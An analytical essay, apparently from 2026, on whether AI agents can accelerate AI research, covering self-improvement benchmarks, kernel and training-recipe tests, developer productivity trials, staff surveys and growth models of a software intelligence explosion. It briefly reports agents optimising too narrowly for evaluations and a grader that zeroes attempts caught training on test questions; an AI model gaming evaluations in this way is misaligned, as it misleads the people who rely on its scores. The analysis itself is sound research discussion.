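| PostTrainBench Lite | Train a raw model for one benchmark | Share of the gap to the developer's finished model closed | 38.8% | 50.3% |
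| Research debugging | Fix faults from real experiments | Share of faults resolved | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| RSI Index | | Combined score | 41.7% | 57.9% |

The index isn't a plain average of the four scores, which would be about 47% for Sol. The separate scores are more informative than the index because they show how uneven the progress is.

### Code for the processors

Kernels are the easiest part of the pipeline to check. A program gives the old and the new kernel the same inputs, compares their outputs and times both. This takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require training a model.

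Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of check in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
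3. The scoring function runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail early.
4. Promising versions go into the database, which also keeps programs that differ from the leaders, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon.

One target was a kernel that multiplies matrices, the grids of numbers that make up a neural network. A matrix is too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of the matrix shapes collected from real use, and the researchers tested the new rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

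The two numbers differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. If it takes up a share *f* of that time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

share of training time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.19, so a total saving of 0.01 means that the kernel took about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's running time to zero, training would have taken only about 5% less time. A saving of 1% is worth a lot on a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a company would need about 69 such savings to halve its training time.

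Developers can also train a model specifically for this work. Clark describes one example, CUDA Agent, in *Import AI 448*. ByteDance and Tsinghua University made it by training an existing model on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks. The agent measures where a program spends its time, rewrites the slow part, then compiles and tests the result. It repeats this until its version is at least 5% faster than the output of a standard automatic optimiser. On the hardest level of KernelBench, a public test, it beat that optimiser on 92% of tasks.

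A kernel that runs fast in isolation may not speed up training. When Srikanth and colleagues moved their agents' kernels from an isolated test into a real training program, many crashed or lost most of their speed-up. A developer therefore has to time the whole program as well as the kernel, which takes longer.

### Training recipes

Anthropic gives each model it releases the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

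A 52-fold speed-up means that more than 98% of the starting code's running time was avoidable. A company's main training program can't contain nearly that much waste after years of work by engineers. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more meaningful, since they all began with the same code. The human figure is for one working day at most, so it doesn't show how fast an expert could make the code with more time.

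Agents do much worse on OpenAI's NanoGPT test, where they fall far short of the best human solution. An agent gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and has to train a model to a set quality of text prediction in as little time as possible. OpenAI reports that the best human solution saves 72.38% of the baseline's training time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Sol saves 9.69% on average, making its solutions only about 1.1 times as fast, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra does better, with 14.5%. An attempt that brings no improvement scores zero, so the average may hide some good attempts.

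The two tests probably give such different results because they reward different things. In Anthropic's test, an agent can succeed by doing the same calculation more efficiently. In NanoGPT, it can also save time by getting the model to learn more from each step, but it has to train the model to find out whether a change does that. These training runs are slow and their results are noisy. GPT-6 Astra has since outperformed Sol on the NanoGPT test.

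In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source project that shows how simple such experiments can be. A coding agent may edit only one file, the program that trains a small language model. It makes a change, runs the training for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and undoes it otherwise. Because every run lasts five minutes, a larger network completes fewer training steps, and the agent keeps it only if it still predicts better.

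Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on code he had already tuned by hand. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. Most of these adjusted settings, such as how strongly the program pulls parameters towards zero, but the agent also found that a scaling factor was missing from the attention calculation. The changes still worked when Karpathy applied them together to a network twice as deep. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

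That is a more believable estimate of how much agents can improve good code than a factor of 52. The gains also carried over to a larger model, which is encouraging for premise 2, although both models were tiny by current standards.

### New algorithms or better settings

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to OpenAI's index of the same name, gives agents more freedom. In one task, an agent has 24 hours and one H100 to improve a small program that trains a language model on Wikipedia text. The score, in bits per byte, measures how much information is needed on average to correct the model's predictions, so lower is better. Vals AI then uses the submitted program to train a model from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each, and tests the resulting models on text the agent never saw.

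The starting program scored 1.37. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.823 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.831, both better than the 0.85 that human researchers published in 2019. Those researchers had trained for 175 hours on an older chip, so the agents' programs were far more efficient. But the agents could draw on research published since 2019, and the two test procedures were not identical.

In the strongest programs, the agents not only tuned settings but also replaced parts of the network and changed what the model had to predict during training. Opus 5.5, for instance, gave the network a way to recognise patterns several bytes long and had it predict one extra byte ahead. Both ideas came from earlier papers. Vals AI concludes that the best agents mainly combined and tuned known techniques, and that none introduced a new general-purpose method.

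Running more experiments didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and scored 0.948, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and scored 0.854. Vals AI judged the agents good at running experiments and catching misleading measurements, but poor at identifying the directions most worth pursuing. These are single runs on small tasks, so the ranking of models could easily change.

Anthropic reasonably replies to the complaint about originality that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An agent that only combines known techniques could therefore still do much of the work that improves models, though it would depend on people, or on a better agent, for the next large idea.

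### Data and post-training

Changing what a model learns from is harder to get right than changing how fast it learns. In another of Vals AI's tasks, an agent must improve an open 35-billion-parameter model's ability to answer financial questions using tools. The agent has 30 hours, 16 GPUs, internet access, 27 sample questions and $100 to spend on other models. Vals AI then tests the resulting model three times on 126 hidden questions.

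The model scored 35.4% before any training. Of the 27 agents, seven raised its score, two left it unchanged and 18 lowered it, some only slightly. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the best result, 44.5%. Fable 5.1 trained two versions, found that neither gave better answers, and instead raised the score to 40.0% by submitting the original model with better instructions.

Two agents illustrate why some attempts succeeded and others failed. Claude Opus 5 examined the model's mistakes and found that about 84% of the model's early document searches left out a required piece of information. It generated training examples to correct this fault, and the final score was 42.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500, then chose a version of the model based on whether it completed simulated tool calls, without adequately checking whether the answers were right. The score fell to 3.5%.

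OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite is easier in one respect, because its agents start with models that have had only pretraining. An agent has five hours and one GPU to raise a model's score on a single benchmark, such as school mathematics or writing short programs. Matching the starting model scores 0, and matching the version that the model's developer finished for general use scores 1. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a 0 to any attempt where it finds some.

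Sol's 50.3% means it closed about half of the gap on average. This isn't half of a developer's work, since the finished version has to be good at many things and the agent's model at only one. OpenAI adds that its models often fall back on a narrow set of strategies. With more time to reason, they sometimes optimise so narrowly for the evaluation that performance suffers.

### Building practice tasks

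Models also need environments to practise in, and agents can now build these in large numbers. The 5,758 machine-learning tasks used to train *Frontis-MA1* came partly from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. For each competition, an automated system downloads the files and writes a task description. It also generates one program that splits the data into a public part and hidden answers, and another that scores submissions. The system then runs both programs on a sample submission. If anything fails, it uses the error message to try again, dropping the task after a limited number of attempts.

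This check establishes that the environment runs, but the task may still be worthless because the public data revethe hidden answers or a trivial rule solves it. A language model therefore assesses each task's validity, difficulty and data quality, and the developers keep only the tasks it recommends. This is a much weaker check than running a program, because it relies on a model's opinion. *Frontis-MA1* improved on tasks kept out of training, which suggests that enough of the environments were sound but doesn't show how many were faulty.

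### Finding faults

A fault in a training program can waste days of computing before anyone notices. OpenAI's debugging test uses 41 real cases from its own research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, up from 28 for Sol two months earlier.

Agents are well suited to debugging because it requires searching through a lot of code and logs, and because a suspected cause is often easy to confirm. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two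 or three days.

Crashes are easier for agents to fix than subtler faults because it is obvious when the crashes stop. A fault that makes a model slightly worse produces no error message, and checking that it has been fixed may require another training run.

### A research project from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents carried out a whole research project on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. If the weaker model supplies the training answers, some will be wrong, and the stronger model may learn the mistakes. A good method gets the stronger model to perform better than the weaker one.

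Anthropic measured success as a share of the gap between two scores. The lower score was the weak supervisor's own, and the higher was the strong model's after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean a score of 65%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. They used 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working full-time for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that an agent is a better researcher hour for hour, but that may not matter to a company that can run many agents at this price.

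More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A search that tries many ideas against one score may find a method that suits only the models and data in the experiment. Human researchers have the same problem, but agents can try far more ideas before anyone tests whether the best one works elsewhere.

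### From small experiments to real models

The clearest case of an agent training a released model is GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the models OpenAI launched in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a brief prompt to find suitable training settings, choose GPUs, start the run and check that it was working. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol adapted it to a smaller model and ran the job. He said this might otherwise have taken two staff researchers an extra two weeks.

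This was useful work on a real product, but it was not a complete cycle of recursive self-improvement, because people had developed the recipe and Luna is weaker than the model that trained it.

OpenAI has since raised its assessment of its models. It placed GPT-6 Astra's debugging score below the level that would indicate "High" capability for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as comparable to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In September, the company had said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

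Agents can now do much of the work of optimising kernels, tuning small training programs, building practice tasks, finding faults and adapting an existing recipe to another model. Post-training a model for a new purpose is only partly automated, since most agents in Vals AI's test made their model worse. OpenAI states that its small-scale tests do not demonstrate the ability to design a frontier pretraining run, reduce its risks in advance or operate it. An agent can test a small change in five minutes, but a mistake in a frontier run can waste months of computing, so someone has to judge which small results will still hold at full size.

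## From faster coding to faster research

Premise 3 is that faster engineering speeds up AI research as a whole. Agents already do much of the engineering behind a model. But researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to finish, interpret the results and argue about what to try next, and faster coding does little to speed up any of that.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour research project, and agents make the coding eight times as fast. The coding then takes five hours and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 65 hours and is about 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 60 hours, so the project could be at most about 1.67 times as fast.

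This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among several processors. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Once coding is eight times as fast, speeding it up further helps less than a modest improvement in everything else. If AI also made the other 60 hours of work 1.3 times as fast, the project would be 1.95 times as fast, well above the limit from speeding up coding alone. The result also depends heavily on how much of the work is coding. If coding took 80 of the 100 hours, the eightfold speed-up alone would make the project 3.3 times as fast.

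Outsiders have to guess that share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how their researchers spend their time, because current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide little information about work such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. Anthropic has already hit one limit of this kind, because its staff can't review code as fast as agents now produce it.

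### What people do with the time they save

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but faster coding changes which work is worth doing. A researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of five designs to try might now build and test all five, if there is enough computing power. Coding and testing would then replace some of the thinking, and the limit of 1.67 would no longer apply.

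METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do the work they did before they had AI. This is what Amdahl's law calculates.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become.

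In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer writes four documents and eight changes a day. The old day's work would now take six hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.5. The uplift in value lies between the two. If a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, a formula that rewards a balance of both, the uplift in value is 1.41.

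The three figures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures are 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks. This ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps them and dividing their time accordingly, so it can fail in practice.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that uplift on new tasks can exaggerate the gain in value by any factor. One of them began making personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. An app now took minutes instead of months, but the author had made almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks like this "Cadillac tasks".

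AI companies also use AI to do work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, because otherwise someone might have started on them earlier.

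### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Kwa tried to work out how much more research this represents. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

The answer depends on two unknowns: how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and how far code can replace other work. In the simplest version, research output is a product of code and other work, and AI helps only with the code. The researcher's uplift *U* is then

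*U* = *M*^β

where *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median of what other people considered reasonable. With *M* at 8, the uplift is 2.83. If β were 40%, as in the example of the 100-hour project, it would be 2.3, compared with 1.54 under Amdahl's law. The difference comes from letting extra code make up for some of the other work.

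Kwa then varied how well code can replace other work. If it is a poor replacement, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers shift to other research and coding falls from 50% to 17% of their time. They can still produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. In that case, their uplift is 2.75.

If code is instead a very good replacement, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, nearly twice as much as before. AI then needs to make each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive to explain the eightfold output, and the researchers' uplift is 3.07.

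The coding speed-ups in these two cases differ by a factor of more than five, yet the uplifts are nearly equal. This is partly a coincidence, because the two unknowns cancel best when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now spend their time would help show which case is closer to the truth, since 17% and 95% are easy to tell apart.

The eightfold figure also seems to rule out the most pessimistic case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers spent half their time coding and coding became instant, they could at most double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code.

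All of this assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa gives three reasons why it may not be:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who were free to use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 2.6.
- People may ask for code that they barely need. METR's own staff have produced things like a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.
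- People may spend more time on code than is useful because they enjoy making it with AI.

In a more detailed model, where AI speeds up high-stakes code less than low-stakes code, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI code is also 1.8 times as wordy, the range falls to 1.84–2.08. Wordiness probably can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output per person more than tripled over the next two quarters. Kwa gives a central estimate of 2.5 and considers an uplift below 2 unlikely.

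That may be too confident. The model uses the time people choose to spend on code to estimate its value. This works only if they judge fairly well how much AI helps them, but the best experiment on this question found that they did not.

### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a computer decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

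Earlier studies had measured productivity by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests, and found gains of 14% to 51%. These counts can rise even if productivity doesn't, for example if AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before assigning them and measuring how long they took.

The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial. They also worked on large projects that they knew extremely well, where an assistant can help less. The gap between what they believed and what happened still matters, because most later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

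METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

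METR considers even these results unreliable, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

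Suppose nine of a developer's tasks take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no speedup. One participant told METR that they avoided this kind of task.

Some selection had occurred in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much selection affected the results of the second trial. The overall speed-up was about 6%, or 20% under assumptions deliberately favourable to AI, which is still far below what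 developers usually report. However, the adjustment can only extrapolate from the people and tasks that remained in the trial.

Developers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often did something else while an agent worked. This problem will get worse. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

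### Output and surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from a relevant workplace, but they have no control group. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic says the 80% figure is conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and other programs generate some of the remaining code. Company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

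Agents can write a large share of the code without speeding up the work much. An engineer saves no time if instructing and correcting an agent takes as long as writing the code would have, even though the agent wrote all of it.

The eightfold increase in output is more informative because it is a change in quantity, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The company also gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The choice of baseline makes some difference because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to rise in 2025.

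In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The question's wording excludes some "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't have done without AI. If AI sped up only coding, then by Amdahl's law, coding must have taken up at least 75% of the original working time for the same work to go four times as fast. Either AI also helped a good deal with the rest, or people were thinking mainly of the tasks that it had made much faster.

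Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported uplift of 4 times to about 2.7 times. But nobody knows whether people with much better tools and far more practice overestimate by as much.

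METR had already found fault with an earlier and smaller Anthropic survey, which asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The employees reported productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. But the main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and Anthropic relied on the answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised several features of the survey:

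- The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero had to give the same answer.
- The survey's introduction and headings told employees that the company was using it to rule out a dangerous capability.
- Anthropic followed up with the five people whose answers had suggested a higher risk, which may have put pressure on them to lower their estimates.

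Anthropic had also reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although METR noted that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, the possibility that matters most for premise 3.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview with 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations with the respondents, as they had before, but this time it did not hold any.

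In METR's own survey, the size of the reported gain depended on whether the question was about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while three questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2. We would expect this gap if people spend some of the time they save on less valuable tasks.

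Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

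### Which number premise 3 needs

Lines of code, self-reports, task speed-ups and research progress can change by different amounts in the same project. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new data mix makes a model better at arithmetic. Without AI, the researcher spends two days writing 200 lines of code, waits three days for the experiment, and spends five days planning the comparison and interpreting the results. An agent writes the code in a quarter of a day but uses 1,000 lines.

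The number of lines has risen fivefold, and the coding task is eight times as fast, taking a quarter of a day instead of two days. The researcher, who remembers how tedious the typing was, might report being three times as fast. But the whole project takes eight and a quarter days instead of ten, so it is only about 1.2 times as fast. If the new mix turns out to be useless, the project may not bring a better model any closer.

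Premise 3 depends on research progress, meaning how much sooner a company gets better models because AI helped. Uplift in value is the closest of the other measures, but it applies to one person's work. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling staff or their productivity, because experiments also need computing power and each further advance takes more effort. It put the overall effect of the reported fourfold uplift at less than a factor of two.

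Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. It makes the disagreement about uplift easier to judge:

| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Pace of progress under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.66 |
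| Median of Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 |

The first estimate comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which takes the staff's answer literally. On that reading, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely and says a true fourfold uplift would radically shorten its forecasts. Its own figure is a low-confidence guess based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees.

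The two lower estimates are more believable than the staff's. The staff had to judge what would have happened without AI, a hard question that people in METR's trial got badly wrong, and the other two estimates try to correct for that kind of error. In June, after the release of a stronger model, Anthropic still judged the acceleration to be "well short" of a lasting doubling caused by AI. It also judged that the gains were concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic doesn't publish all the measurements behind them.

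Premise 3 is therefore probably true, but the effect on research is smaller than an eightfold increase in code suggests. As of mid-2026, AI was probably making research at a leading company between a quarter and two thirds faster. Agents have improved since then, but further gains in coding speed will accelerate research less and less unless agents also take over more of the other work.

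## Whether the feedback would sustain itself

Research that runs 1.66 times as fast brings the next model sooner, but the gain could stop there. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the gains outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress and the limits on computing power, so that each improvement makes the next one come faster. Economists have a simple growth model that shows which numbers matter here, but nobody has good measurements of them.

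### The growth model

Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and let *E* be research effort. In the model,

growth rate of *S* = *c* · *E*^λ · *S*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent β expresses that ideas get harder to find. A developer can strip the duplicated pages out of its training data only once, and the next improvement of the same size takes more work.

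As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on fixed hardware. Doubling *S* then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*, and (with a different constant) the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *c* · *S*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as *S* rises only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. When *r* is above 1, doubling research input more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to double research input again.

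When λ = 1, each doubling of *S* takes about 0.89 times as long as the previous one if *r* = 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long if *r* = 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years at *r* = 1.2 and about twelve years at *r* = 0.8, compared with five years at a constant pace.

At *r* = 1.2, the ever shorter intervals add up to about four and a half years, so the formula gives an infinite *S* at that point. The formula must therefore stop being true at some earlier date. I find the infinity less interesting than how slowly such an explosion starts.

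The fifth doubling still takes nearly four months, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. At *r* = 3, all ten doublings take about 16 months. The pace therefore depends on how far *r* is from the threshold as well as which side it is on.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both grew steadily. If both triple every year, *r* is 1.

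Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson brought this method into the debate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating after AI had taken over AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, followed with an estimate from computer vision, while Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) had used computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argued that the evidence was shakier than people realised. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets these results beside a new one:

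| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

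Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The inputs are also poor, since published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten and staff numbers are only a rough measure of research effort. The companies' computing power also grew enormously in these years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, dividing all of it by the growth in staff overstates how productive people were, and therefore how productive the AI that might replace them would be.

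Davidson, whose own median was once about 3, raised a related worry. Each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms at a new scale, where easy gains remained. On fixed hardware, those gains would run out.

The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and gets two conditions for the feedback to sustain itself instead of one. Models have to run on less compute, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. They also have to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the rest of the research.

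For the second condition, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. METR didn't design its suite to represent a research job, so I expect the true uncertainty to be even wider.

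The first condition, with a return of 1.07, has the narrowest margin. Each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to keep the loop going.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much existing studies disagree. The simulations are more useful for showing how heavily the outcome depends on efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model does not include experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.

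### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

That omission could be decisive. A million AI researchers with nowhere to run their experiments would mostly be writing proposals.

Let research effort be an equal-weighted product of labour *L* and experiment compute *K*:

*E* = √(*L* · *K*)

If *K* is fixed and *L* rises with *S*, doubling *S* multiplies research effort by only about 1.41. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λ/2−β), so growth accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. None of the central values in the table is that high. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, as it roughly does in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for AI companies, the threshold rises to 3.

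If research effort is modelled as labour multiplied by compute, more labour can still partly make up for a shortage of compute. If the two can't replace each other at all, adding AI researchers stops increasing research effort once they are using all the available compute. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find.

There are many cases in between. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which the two inputs replace each other fairly well, but less well than in the product:

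*E* = (½ · *K*^ρ + ½ · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

Here, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is high, but it depends heavily on the weights, which nobody knows. If compute starts with a weight of two thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls to about eightfold, and with a weight of one third it rises above 240-fold.

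Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' purchases to estimate how well compute and labor substitute for each other. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in its relative price leads companies to use more than 1% more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. They estimated an increase of 2.58%, which would mean that compute is not an obstacle.

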